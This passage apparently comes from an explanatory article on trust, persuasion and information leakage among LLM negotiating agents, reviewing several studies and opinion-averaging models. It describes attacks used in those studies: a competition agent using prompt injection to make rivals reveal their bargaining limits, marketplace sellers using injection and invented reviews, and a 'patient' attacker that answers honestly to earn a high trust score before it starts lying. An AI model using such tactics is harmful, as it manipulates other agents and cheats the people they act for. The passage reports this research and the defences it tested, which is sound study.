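In the first method, the trustee made small talk with the trustor for three turns. The researchers tried eight versions of the trustee's instructions, which told it, for example, to be funny, pay compliments or offer help. In the second, they gave the trustor one of six prewritten conversations, some between established creative partners and others between agents just getting to know each other. In the third, they described the relationship in the trustor's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before any conversation. One version described the trustee as a long-time collaborator. They tested these prompts with and without small talk. The trustor could never check whether the trustee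 had helped it in the past.

They then measured trust in three ways:

- **A questionnaire.** The trustor answered 18 questions from a scale that psychologists use for close relationships, covering the partner's dependability, faith in the partner, and the partner's predictability.
- **Investment games.** The trustor had a budget of $10, $1,000 or $100,000 and chose how much to send to the trustee. The trustee would receive a multiple of that amount and could return some of it or nothing.
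- **Persuasion.** The trustee argued against the answer that the trustor normally gave to a question. There were 434 contentious yes/no questions, such as whether the moon has an atmosphere, and 1,225 comparisons between politicians.

For any given question and model, the trustee's argument was the same under every method.

The table shows how much each method raised or lowered the scores, in percentage points, compared with asking the model directly. Each figure is an average over the three models and all versions of the method.

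| Method | Faith in partner | Investing $10 | Investing $100,000 | Persuasion, yes/no questions | Persuasion, politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | +11 | +7 | −1 | +17 | +8 |
| Prewritten conversation | +9 | +9 | −3 | +13 | +4 |
| System prompt | +3 | +11 | +8 | +12 | +9 |
| System prompt and small talk | +10 | +8 | −5 | +21 | +12 |

Every method made the agents easier to persuade. A trustee with no instructions on how to build rapport did about as well as one told to be funny or sympathetic, so the style of small talk hardly mattered. The relationship described in the trustor's system prompt had a larger effect. Telling the trustor only that it was talking to another AI raised persuasion on the yes/no questions by about 1 point, while describing a mentoring relationship raised it by 20.

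Small talk was compared with no conversation, so some of its effect may come from having any conversation before the question. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the system prompts worked without a prior conversation.

### Why a trust test can miss a vulnerability

Small talk made DeepSeek-V3 much easier to persuade, even though its answers to the questionnaire barely changed after trust-building and it invested less at higher stakes. A developer who ran only the questionnaire and the investment test might conclude that small talk had no effect on the agent or made it more careful.

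To see how far the measures agreed, Buyl and colleagues compared how much each of the 24 versions of the methods raised each score. The two persuasion tests ranked the versions similarly, with a correlation of 0.88. Correlations between the questionnaire scales and persuasion ran from −0.34 to 0.13, and those between investment and persuasion from −0.26 to −0.04. The most negative correlation, −0.54, was between faith in the partner and investing $1,000.

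With only 24 versions, a correlation weaker than about 0.4 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance. The data therefore don't show that reported trust is correlated with resistance to persuasion, though they do show that a developer can't use one measure to predict another.

The mismatch may arise because a questionnaire asks for an opinion about the partner, while an investment game makes the possible loss obvious. Buyl and colleagues suspect that models often give the answer that will please. In their baseline scores, the average investment fell from 71% of a $10 budget to 60% of a $100,000 budget, even with no trust-building. A factual claim may not prompt the same caution, so an agent could refuse to pay a deposit and still believe a friendly seller who says the going rate is 86.

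A better test would use the decisions the agent will actually face. To test a buying agent, a developer could have a friendly seller and a curt one make the same claim, then compare the prices the agent accepts from each.

### Trust and over-disclosure

Trust can also change what an agent reveals. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of agents in which one held sensitive information and the other asked for help with a task. They ran 1,488 conversations across 19 scenarios set in companies, a deep-sea expedition and a Mars colony.

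The over-exposure rate is the share of conversations in which the final answer revealed more information than the task required. A project manager preparing a budget, for example, needs the team's total payroll but not each person's salary. In the strictest version, any sensitive information counts as over-exposure.

Xu and colleagues set trust at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. These levels differ only in the wording of the role prompts, where the agent is told, for example, that it doesn't trust an employee at all or that it trusts him very much, so the agents didn't form this trust from evidence. The table gives over-exposure rates in percent. AgentScope, LangGraph and AutoGen are software frameworks that manage conversations between agents.

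| Model and framework | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, AgentScope | 5 | 34 | 41 |
| DeepSeek, AgentScope | 12 | 42 | 50 |
| Qwen, AgentScope | 13 | 37 | 56 |
| Llama-3-8B, AgentScope | 5 | 22 | 71 |
| DeepSeek, LangGraph | 26 | 46 | 47 |
| DeepSeek, AutoGen | 38 | 55 | 56 |

The over-disclosure rate rose with trust in every row. It also varied with the framework. With the same role prompts and low trust, DeepSeek over-disclosed 12% of the time in AgentScope and 38% in AutoGen.

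In one scenario that comes close to a negotiation, the manager of a gold company wants a client's business but has to keep several facts secret, including that the company is nearly bankrupt. The client presses for these facts, and learning about the bankruptcy risk would show the client how badly the manager needs the deal. In AgentScope, moving from low to high trust raised the over-exposure rate from 25% to 55% for Qwen and from 25% to 62.5% for Llama-3-8B, while GPT's rate stayed at zero.

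Some of the other disclosures may have been sensible. In one scenario, the gold warehouse is on fire and the manager can't move the gold alone. Giving the door code to a trusted employee counts as over-exposure, but if the manager refuses, the company could lose all its gold.

The other half of the paradox is that trust supposedly helps agents complete their tasks. The evidence for this is weak, because the success rates Xu and colleagues give for Llama-3-8B (5%, 22% and 71%) are identical to its over-exposure rates.

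Two defences reduced over-exposure in tests. The first splits a secret among several agents, so that no single agent can give it away. The second adds a guardian agent that checks each reply against a policy before it goes out. At high trust, splitting reduced Llama-3-8B's over-exposure rate from 71% to 38%, and the guardian reduced it to 36%. DeepSeek's rate fell from 50% to 39% with splitting and to 40% with the guardian.

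Both defences require extra messages and time. Splitting raised over-exposure at low trust, from 12% to 21% for DeepSeek and from 5% to 15% for Llama-3-8B. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the additional messages, which count as slight exposure under their strict measure even when they contain no personal data. At low trust, the guardian lowered DeepSeek's over-exposure rate to 10% but raised Llama-3-8B's to 9%. Xu and colleagues say the defences don't materially reduce task success, but they evaluate the defences only by exposure.

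Overtly malicious requests, such as impersonation, led to less over-exposure (20%) than unexpected or urgent ones (41%). A policy that screens only for signs of an attack would therefore miss many leaks.

### Warmth and dominance in 180,098 negotiations

Neither of these experiments measured deal outcomes. A much larger study did, but it measured warmth rather than trust. Among people, warmth tends to build trust and make them more willing to share information.

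In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents took part in 180,098 negotiations, all run on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final round, 197 agents bargained over an employment contract, a rental contract and the price of a chair. Each contract covered several issues, so the parties could gain by conceding on those they cared less about.

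GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests). A set could score high on both. One of the researchers separately rated a fifth of the instructions and largely agreed with the scores.

The table shows how an agent's own result changed with ten more points of warmth. Results are in dollars for the price games and in points for the contract games.

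| Game | Share ending in a deal | Change over all negotiations | Change among deals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table price | 75% | +$1.20 | −$1.20 |
| Chair price | 68% | +$0.60 | −$0.20 (not significant) |
| Employment contract | 69% | +22 points | −7 points |
| Rental contract | 63% | +45 points | −18 points |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. Ten more points of warmth were associated with roughly 10% higher odds of a deal in the final-round games and about 20% higher odds in the table game. A failed negotiation earned nothing in the price games and 500 points in the contract games, compared with an average of 1,900 points across all rental negotiations, so avoiding a breakdown could easily make up for slightly worse terms.

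The results for completed deals alone are hard to interpret because warm agents may have reached deals in difficult negotiations that colder agents would have lost. Those deals could have lowered warm agents' average earnings per deal, even if warmth didn't reduce their earnings in easier negotiations.

Dominance helped agents claim more value in two of the four games. In the chair game, a ten-point increase in dominance was associated with an average gain of $0.60 across all negotiations and $0.80 per deal. In the employment game, the gain was about 6 points per deal. The table and rental games showed no significant gain. Vaccaro and colleagues describe dominant agents as prone to breakdowns, but dominance had no significant direct effect on the deal rate in any of the games. Dominant agents had longer conversations, however, and longer conversations more often ended without a deal.

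Warm agents also left their counterparts more satisfied, mostly because their negotiations were more likely to end in a deal. In the chair game, 50 more points of warmth was associated with a satisfaction rating 0.25 higher across all negotiations, but only 0.01 higher among completed deals. The ratings came from LLM agents, but in a separate check, ratings produced this way had a correlation of 0.58 with those of human negotiators.

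Warmth and dominance together explained at most 4% of the variation in any of these results. The researchers also didn't assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other ways. The entrants seem to have drawn the opposite lesson from the first round, because those who entered both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant on average for the final.

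### Obtaining secrets without earning trust

One of the agents that claimed the most value in the competition used prompt injection, which means putting text in a message that the receiving model treats as an instruction. The attack led counterparts to reveal their bargaining positions. When a counterpart then offered less than it had revealed it could give, the agent challenged the offer. The agent ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction.

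The attack worked because the model gave a rival's text the authority that only its owner's instructions should have. It didn't need to make the model believe anything about the rival's character, so a questionnaire about the rival's dependability would be unlikely to detect this weakness.

Another successful agent kept its plans private without antagonising its counterparts. Before negotiating, it analysed its goals, its limits and each counterpart's likely priorities, and it hid this analysis from them. It earned the most points in the contract games, and its counterparts gave it the second-highest satisfaction rating.

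### False credentials and first offers

In a market with many sellers, a buyer can test a seller's claims by comparing offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, examined how well LLM agents do this. The simulated market had up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents representing Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as a certain dish and outdoor seating. A purchase was worth twice the usual price of the items if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise.

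Bansal and colleagues had businesses try several kinds of manipulation. Some claimed false awards, invented customer reviews or made frightening claims about competitors. Others used mild or strong prompt injection. The researchers report vulnerabilities across the models they tested.

A business could also gain an advantage by answering quickly, without using any of these tactics. All the models were strongly biased towards the first proposal they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. Suppose one seller offers our buyer the item at 88, and a second seller offers it at 76 a moment later. If the buyer accepts the first offer, it pays 12 more than it needed to.

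When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and accept their early offers.

The bias towards first offers may reflect trust, or just a tendency to finish the task as soon as possible. Either way, it makes misplaced trust more harmful, because an agent that stops at the first offer never sees the competing price that would expose a false claim about the going rate. These models are no longer the strongest, so newer agents may compare offers better. A marketplace could also reduce the advantage of speed by collecting offers for a fixed period and delivering them together.

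### Does warmth improve the deal or lower an agent's guard?

One view is that warmth raises the total value of a deal by making the parties more willing to say what they need. The other is that warmth makes whichever party discloses information less cautious, so the other side gets a better price.

The human studies partly support the first view, since people who trusted their partners shared more information and reached better joint results. In the competition, warm agents asked more questions, and the parties' combined points were higher in both contract games. But this increase came from avoiding breakdowns, and warmth had no significant effect on combined points among completed deals.

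The employment game, however, was a weak test. Completed deals were worth about 4,290 points to the two parties together, and this total typically varied by only about 87 points, so better information could have added little. The rental game left more room for improvement, since its total of roughly 5,500 points typically varied by about 264, but warmth still had no significant effect on the total. The competition therefore supports the claim that warmth helps agents reach agreement, but not that it helps them find better terms.

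The second view has more direct support from experiments that deliberately changed trust. Buyl and colleagues made agents easier to persuade without changing the arguments, and Xu and colleagues made agents reveal more by telling them to trust. Neither experiment measured prices. In the competition, warm agents earned slightly less per deal, when they should have earned more if warmth made the other side less guarded in bargaining. The friendly instructions may have softened the agent that received them more than they softened its counterpart.

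Both views can be true of the same conversation, because disclosing a need and disclosing a limit have different effects. In the earlier example, the buyer's limit is 90, and express delivery is worth 12 to the buyer and costs the seller 4. If the buyer never mentions the rush, they trade at 80 and each side gains 10. If the buyer mentions it and they split the larger surplus evenly, each gains 14. But if the buyer also reveals that it would pay up to 102 for the item with express delivery, the seller can hold out for 101, leaving the buyer a gain of only 1.

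The combined surplus is 28 in both of the last two cases, so they would look equally successful in a study that measured only joint value. Compared with saying nothing, revealing everything leaves the buyer 4 better off if the seller splits the surplus evenly and 9 worse off if the seller takes nearly all of it. By Coleman's rule, the buyer should reveal everything only if it thinks the chance of an even split is at least 9 / (4 + 9), or about 69%.

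Revealing only the rush is much safer. Even if the seller charges 10 for express delivery on top of the price of 80, the buyer still gains 12. An owner can make this easier by leaving the limit out of the agent's instructions and having separate software reject any deal beyond it.

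## What can one dishonest or stubborn party do to a group?

In a group, a false claim can also reach an agent indirectly, through honest parties that already believe it. Suppose four buyers must agree on a price to offer for a joint order. Three think 80 is right. The fourth secretly works for the seller and says 100 in every round, whatever the others say. Each buyer could buy the item alone from a nearby shop for 90, so the honest three would be worse off with a joint price above 90 than with no joint order.

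### Averaging the group's prices

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of how such a group changes its mind in 1974. In each round, every party replaces its price with a weighted average of all the prices in the group, including its own:

x_i(t + 1) = w_i1 × x_1(t) + w_i2 × x_2(t) + … + w_in × x_n(t).

Here n is the number of parties, x_i(t) is party i's price in round t, and w_ij is the weight that party i gives to party j's price. No weight is negative, and each party's weights add up to 1. w_ij can stand for trust in the sense of willingness to act, since party i ignores party j's price when w_ij is zero.

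If the honest buyers treat all four prices equally, each gives the fourth buyer a weight of 0.25. The other 0.75 goes to honest prices, which are all the same, so the three move together:

new price = 0.75 × old price + 0.25 × 100.

The honest buyers go from 80 to 85, then to 88.75, and then to 91.6, which is more than the shop charges. Each round closes a quarter of the remaining distance to 100, so the distance after t rounds is 20 × 0.75^t. After ten rounds the buyers are at about 98.9. With a weight of 0.05, the distance is 20 × 0.95^t, so they are at about 88 after ten rounds and don't pass 90 until the fourteenth.

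In both cases, the other buyers reach 100 if they talk for long enough. The fourth buyer stays at 100 because it gives the others no weight, and it needs neither a good argument nor a good reputation to move them. Lower trust only slows their move to 100, which helps if the talks have a deadline.

### Holding on to a starting price

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added stubbornness to the model in 1990. Let s_i, between 0 and 1, be the weight that party i always gives to its own starting price x_i(0). Then

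x_i(t + 1) = s_i × x_i(0) + (1 − s_i) × [w_i1 × x_1(t) + … + w_in × x_n(t)].

With s_i = 0 this is DeGroot's model. With s_i = 1 the party never moves, which describes the fourth buyer. Suppose each honest buyer has a stubbornness of 0.2 and gives the fourth buyer a weight of 0.25. Their price x stops changing when

x = 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × (0.75x + 25).

This simplifies to 0.4x = 36, so x is 90.

| Weight on the fourth buyer | Honest buyers' stubbornness | Price after ten rounds | Price in the long run |
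|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 98.9 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 88.0 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 89.9 | 90 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 83.1 | 83.3 |

If w is the weight on the fourth buyer and s the honest buyers' stubbornness, they end up a fraction

(1 − s) × w / (s + (1 − s) × w)

of the way from 80 to 100. When s is zero this fraction is 1 for any positive w. Once s is above zero, lower trust changes where the group ends up as well as how fast it gets there. For a group to be robust, then, each honest party needs something that repeated talk doesn't wear away, such as its own invoice or the shop's price.

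Stubbornness makes agreement harder, though. Suppose three honest buyers start at 76, 80 and 84, weight each other equally, and have no one among them working for the seller. With s = 0, they all move to 80 in one round. With s = 0.2 they stop at 79.2, 80 and 80.8, and with s = 0.5 at 78, 80 and 82. Someone then has to concede the remaining difference, or the joint order fails.

Both models suit opinions, such as what a fair price is, better than they suit offers. An agent that sticks to its reservation value would leave the joint order once the price passed 90, so the fourth buyer might cause a breakdown instead of an overpayment.

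### Do groups of LLM agents move this way?

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) tested the Friedkin–Johnsen model on six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Groups of agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. Half the questions tested common sense, and half asked which software tool suited a request. The researchers gave one agent in each group a wrong answer, presented it as the agent's own belief, and told the agent to keep defending it. In every round, each agent reported a probability for each option.

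The agents talked in ordinary language and never calculated the formula. The researchers later fitted its weights and stubbornness to the probabilities the agents had reported. R², the share of the variation in those probabilities that the formula accounts for, was 0.85 to 0.98, depending on the language model and task. When the researchers fitted the formula to the rounds up to the seventh and predicted the last three, R² was 0.77 to 0.97.

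The formula also predicts that an attacker's influence depends on its position in the network. In a star network, one central agent (the hub) talks to everyone, and the others talk only to the hub. Suppose there are six agents, and each honest agent's final opinion is half its own starting view and half the average of the views it hears. By the researchers' equations, the attacker's starting view then makes up about 58% of the group's final average if the attacker is the hub, 31% if everyone talks to everyone, and 23% if the attacker is at the edge of a star.

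The experiments produced the same order. Attack success was 65% from the hub, 33% in fully connected groups and 24% from the edge. Abedini and colleagues defined attack success as the share of honest agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, counting only questions that the whole group got right without an attacker. Going from four agents to eight generally reduced attack success, but an attacker at the hub kept most of its advantage.

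An attacker can account for more than half of a group's final average without extra attention if the honest agents are pliable enough. In a fully connected group of six where honest agents keep half their starting view, the attacker needs two thirds of their attention to do this. If they keep only a fifth of their starting view, the attacker needs one sixth of their attention, which is less than the one fifth it would get if they divided their attention equally.

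### Adjusting trust as the discussion goes on

Abedini and colleagues also tried to defend the groups by reducing the attacker's influence. The system's owner checked agents' answers on some questions, calculated a trust score for each agent, and attached the score to that agent's messages. The receiving agents were instructed in their prompt to follow the high-trust answer even when a simple majority gave a different one.

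In the "warm-up" version, the owner tested every agent on ten practice questions and squared its accuracy to get a fixed trust score, so an agent that got 80% right scored 0.64. In the "sparse" version, all agents started at 0.5 and the owner updated their scores using a random fifth of the real questions. A combined version did both. The "patient" attacker answered the practice questions correctly, then began lying. The table gives attack success in percent.

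| Attacker and defence | Ministral-3-14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no defence | 49 | 22 | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| Ordinary, sparse | 35 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary, warm-up | 21 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Patient, warm-up | 78 | 61 | 83 | 95 | 46 |
| Patient, combined | 36 | 8 | 35 | 15 | 17 |

Against the ordinary attacker, the warm-up scores cut attack success by at least half for every model. Sparse updating helped four of the five models but made MiniMax-M2.5 more vulnerable, although Abedini and colleagues write that the defences helped all the models they tested. Against the patient attacker, frozen scores were much worse than no defence, because honest agents had been prompted to follow a liar with an excellent record. Continued updating undid much of this harm, but three of the five models were still easier to mislead than they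 had been with no trust scores and an ordinary attacker.

The defence works only if its owner knows some of the right answers. In a negotiation, a marketplace could check whether a seller delivered on time, but it usually couldn't check whether the seller's limit was really 86. Scores based on behaviour, like those that exposed the saboteur over 20 games in Sarker and colleagues' study, don't require knowing the right answers, but a patient saboteur could presumably mislead them too.

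### When agents agree for other reasons

Several papers from June 2026 question how much of an LLM group's behaviour comes from the agents influencing each other.

Under either averaging model, no opinion can leave the range of the starting opinions, so buyers who start at 80 and 100 can't end at 105. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) found that LLM agents can break this rule. Three agents diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms over five rounds of revision, each reading one neighbour's answer. The probability they gave the correct disease often rose above any agent's starting value. Pokharel and Dantu attribute this to a hidden anchor, a view from the model's training that keeps pulling on the agent's answer whatever its neighbour writes.

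To check that the anchors were real, they fitted the anchors on two runs of a case and used them to predict a third. For Llama-3.1-70B, the anchor model accounted for 44% of the variation in how opinions changed between rounds, while the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models each accounted for about 5%. The anchor did not improve predictions on average for Qwen3-32B (8%, against about 10%), and it made them much worse for gpt-oss-20b. Anchors therefore seem to matter for some language models and not others.

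The classical models did poorly in this test, explaining at most 13% of the changes in opinion. Abedini and colleagues' scores look far better, partly because they measured the opinions themselves rather than changes in them. An agent's opinion is usually close to the one it held in the previous round, so a formula can predict opinions well without explaining much of how they change. Their groups also included an agent instructed to push a wrong answer, which gave the others something to react to.

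Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, simulated groups of 30 agents arguing about climate change, vaccines and gun control. They added a term to the Friedkin–Johnsen formula that pulls every agent towards the same fixed opinion. This term cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. The weight on an agent's own starting opinion, which represents stubbornness in the formula, never rose above 0.04, so stubbornness hardly mattered here. For several combinations of model and topic, a formula with no influence between agents gave the best predictions.

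Probine and colleagues warn that the shared pull may partly reflect their prompts or how they turned text into numbers. Training may also have given a model firm views on vaccines and climate change, but it would not have done so on a seller's private costs.

A group can therefore agree without anyone having persuaded anyone. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) tests for this by running the same discussion from different starting opinions. The final opinion shifts with the starting opinions if the agents are averaging their views, but stays the same if it comes from the model's built-in view. When asked what share of the Earth's surface is under water, groups run on Qwen3.7 Max settled on the correct figure of 71% whether they started at 15% or 90%, while DeepSeek and Gemini groups stayed near their starting figures. On debatable claims, such as whether remote work is good, groups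 on all four models tested averaged their starting opinions.

Bargaining is probably mostly a case of averaging, because training doesn't teach a model one particular seller's limit. But training may well teach it what rice usually costs. If four agents running on the same model all settle at 80, the owner could rerun the talks with starting prices of 60 and 100 before concluding that the discussion produced the result.

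Yang also measured how far an agent moves towards a single neighbour's number. Claude Opus 4.8 moved 15% of the way and DeepSeek V4 Pro 43%. This movement may be ordinary anchoring on a number rather than trust in the neighbour (the trust weight w), because agents moved about as far towards a number that came from nobody in particular. In that test, DeepSeek moved 50% of the way towards such a number and 47% towards a neighbour's.

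How far a model moved towards a single neighbour didn't predict how groups behaved, either. Claude and GPT-5.5 moved least towards a single neighbour, but groups run on them converged in free-text discussions among six agents. DeepSeek groups stayed far apart. Across 15 models, the correlation between one-to-one and group influence was −0.48, which Yang calls only suggestive. A developer who wants to know how a holdout would affect a group of agents should measure it in a group.

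A developer can also impose the formula in code instead of relying on the model to follow it. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, stored each agent's belief as a number outside the language model. One model call turned that number into speech, another turned what the agent heard into a number, and ordinary code updated the belief, with a setting for stubbornness. In groups of 20 agents with mixed stubbornness, beliefs settled close to the levels that the Friedkin–Johnsen formula gives (R² of 0.93 to 0.99). A minority that never yielded pulled the majority further the larger it was, with no sudden tipping point between 5% and 40% of the group.

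The smooth pull follows from the imposed rule, so it isn't evidence of how LLM agents behave without that rule. Translating into and out of language also added errors. In a group with no dishonest party, very pliable agents with an average starting belief of 0.50 should have stayed near 0.50. They did with GPT-5.4, but they drifted to 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout.

### Greedy and sabotaging parties in a bargaining game

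*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of what one bad actor does to LLM agents in a negotiation. It adapts a classroom exercise in which six parties negotiate over a building project with five issues and 720 possible deals. Each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum total it will accept. After 24 rounds of talk, the company proposing the project makes a final offer, which passes if at least five parties get their minimum, including the proposer and the party that funds the project.

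The researchers told the default agents to prefer any acceptable deal to none, and a greedy agent to get as much as it could while still aiming for an agreement. A saboteur stood to gain more from no deal, and they told it to isolate one party by pushing for options that this party would hate and others might like. In one version they named the victim, and in another the saboteur chose it. No agent knew the others' instructions. The table gives the results for GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed.

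| Roles | Final deal acceptable to at least five (%) | Acceptable to all six (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All compromising | 81 | 33 |
| One greedy party that wants limits on the project | 57 | 30 |
| Greedy proposer | 27 | 9 |
| Two greedy parties that stand to benefit from the project | 65 | 15 |
| Saboteur that chooses its victim | 63 | – |
| Saboteur with an assigned victim | 58 | – |

A greedy party sometimes got more in the proposer's final offer, at the expense of others. A saboteur that chose its own victim was often too obvious, and the honest agents responded by repeating what the majority wanted. A saboteur with an assigned victim was more effective, especially when its preferences matched those of the proposer and the funder. The victim then got a lower score in the final deal.

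The researchers ran each version 20 times, so only the fall to 27% is clearly larger than chance would explain. The drop from 81% to 63% could easily be luck. The game's rules also made the task harder when a saboteur was present. A deal could pass with at most one refusal, and the saboteur used that up, as in Sarker and colleagues' game, so every other party had to get its minimum and fewer deals qualified.

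### What the replications found

García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, tested whether the agents needed to talk to each other. With GPT-4o mini, six negotiating agents reached an acceptable deal in 80% of their ten games. A proposer working alone, with only the public description of the game, did so 90% of the time when it answered in one step and 80% when it revised its answer over six steps. The proposer can guess what some parties want from the description, which, for example, names an environmental group and mentions threatened dolphins.

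García and colleagues also point out that the parties never vote. The software counts a party as accepting whenever the final offer meets its minimum, so the other five can affect the result only by changing what the proposer writes. The researchers found that the parties' scores were most unequal in the greedy games, while games with a saboteur were about as unequal as honest ones. They conclude that the saboteur probably changes little because the proposer takes little notice of the other parties.

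*[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026), a second replication, reports that greedy and sabotaging instructions harm the group's results. It also describes two errors in the original scoring code, which lowered the proposer's minimum by 10 points in every case and, if the proposer's last offer was unreadable, scored an earlier one instead. Both errors can inflate the agreement rate, so the percentages in the table are probably somewhat too high.

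The replications differ on how much a saboteur matters, but the greedy proposer's effect is easy to explain. The proposer doesn't need to persuade anyone, because it alone writes the offer that counts. The hub attacker in Abedini and colleagues' experiments had a similar advantage, since every message passed through it. A group worried about one bad party can let the parties take turns proposing, or let any of them put a final offer to a real vote. Both changes reduce the power of any single position without requiring the group to work out who is dishonest.

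### Lower trust also mutes an honest dissenter

The averaging formulas have no term for whether the party that won't move is right. Suppose the fourth buyer is honest after all. It has learned that the shop will soon raise its price to 100 and that the seller's costs have risen, so the seller will no longer accept less than 88. With a stubbornness of 0.2 and a weight of 0.25 on the fourth buyer, the others come up to 90 and the group gets the item. With a weight of 0.05, they stop at about 83, the seller refuses, and each of them pays the shop 100.

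If the group can make only one offer, Coleman's rule shows which weight is better. If the fourth buyer is right, offering 90 saves each buyer 10 compared with the shop's new price, and offering 83.3 saves nothing. If it is lying and the seller would accept 70, offering 90 saves nothing compared with the shop, and offering 83.3 saves 6.7. The higher weight, which leads to the offer of 90, is better only if the chance that the fourth buyer is right is at least 6.7 / (10 + 6.7), or about 40%.

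Abedini and colleagues recognise that making every agent more stubborn also prevents legitimate agreement. They prefer to adjust trust because doing so singles out unreliable agents. But their measure of attack success counts only honest agents that go from a right answer to a wrong one, on questions the group could already answer. A group whose members ignored each other would get a perfect score. The measure doesn't record how often a lone agent with the right answer fails to convince a group that is wrong, so it can't show how much the defence hinders an honest dissenter.

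The warm-up scores could make that drawback serious. Because the owner squares each agent's accuracy, an agent that gets half of the practice questions right has a trust score of 0.25, compared with 0.64 for one that gets 80% right. The lower-scoring agent might be a specialist that does poorly on the practice questions but very well on the subject in dispute. Keeping a separate score for each subject would help, but each score would then be based on fewer answers.

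The group could also weight each claim by the evidence for it. It could give the fourth buyer's unsupported claim a weight of 0.05 and give the shop's published notice of its new price full weight, whoever presents it. An agent working for the seller couldn't produce a genuine notice, so this rule hinders an honest dissenter much less than a liar. A dissenter that is right but has no proof still gets a weight of 0.05, and its group still offers 83 and doesn't get the deal.

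## Why do talks fail when a deal was possible?

A buyer who will pay at most 90 and a seller who will accept no less than 70 end their talks with the buyer offering 76 and the seller asking 84. Any price between those offers would have left both better off than no deal. Several failures can lead to this outcome, so the offers alone don't show what went wrong.

| Cause | How it might happen here |
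|---|---|
| Distrust | The seller promises free delivery at 84. The buyer doesn't believe it and refuses. |
| Holding out | The buyer would gain by paying 84 but expects the seller to ask 78 next. |
| Misreading the other's limit | The buyer thinks the seller would take 60, so 84 looks like an opening bluff. |
| Rigid offers | The buyer repeats 76 whatever the seller does. |
| Arithmetic errors | The seller asks 80 plus 4 for delivery, and the buyer makes that 94. |
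| Too few rounds | The two sides are closing the gap by 2 a round, and time runs out with 8 to go. |

More trust would save the first deal. It might also help a buyer that has misread the seller's limit, if the seller is willing to state that limit honestly, but it wouldn't help an agent that can't do the arithmetic. Even skilled parties lose some deals because each knows only its own limit, so a breakdown doesn't prove distrust or bad bargaining.

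### Waiting for the other side to give in

Holding out can be a sensible response to a counterpart that might never concede. *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), by the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, models this with parties that are either rational or stubborn. A stubborn party names a price and never changes it. A rational party can imitate a stubborn one, and the other side can't tell the difference until the imitator gives in.

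Suppose the seller demands 86 and the buyer demands 74, and both know each other's limits. Whoever gives in gets a surplus of 4, and the other gets 16. Each round of waiting reduces the value of any deal by 15%, so a buyer that waits one more round instead of giving in loses 15% of 4, or 0.6. If the seller gives in during that round, the buyer gains an extra 12. Waiting and giving in are equally good for the buyer when the chance that the seller gives in is 0.6 / 12, or 5% a round.

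In equilibrium, both sides give in at this rate. If the seller gave in more often, the buyer would always wait, and if it gave in less often, the buyer would give in at once. As the rounds pass, each side becomes surer that the other is stubborn. If each starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of this, it becomes certain after about 45 rounds, and by then every rational party has given in. Until then, a rational party is indifferent between waiting and giving in, so its expected surplus is only 4, the same as if it had given in at the start.

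A small difference in reputation for stubbornness can decide who gives in. Suppose the seller has a 10% chance of being stubborn and the buyer only a 1% chance. The seller would need about 90 rounds to become certain that the buyer is stubborn. But neither side keeps waiting once it is certain the other is stubborn, so both must become certain at the same time. The buyer therefore gives in immediately nine times out of ten. If it doesn't, the chance that it is stubborn rises to 10%, the same as the seller's. The seller's expected surplus rises from 4 to 14.8, and the buyer's stays at 4.

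The delay in this model comes from reasonable doubt about whether the other side can concede at all, since nobody lies or miscalculates. Abreu and Gul found that the delay disappears as truly stubborn parties become very rare, if the parties can choose among many possible demands. Stubborn parties may not be rare among LLM agents, because an owner can create one by writing a fixed price into the prompt.

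### Offers that don't respond

*LLM Rationalis?* compares how people and LLM agents make concessions when bargaining over a house, where any price from $225,000 to $235,000 is acceptable to both sides. The human data came from an earlier experiment. Four small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 each played 100 games against a copy of itself.

The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

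offer = d + b × tanh(a × x − c).

Here x is the turn number, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. In the formula, d is the middle of the curve, b is half the distance it covers, a is the pace, and c sets when the movement happens. This curve can start slowly, speed up and then slow down again, while the ordinary concession curves described earlier only speed up or only slow down.

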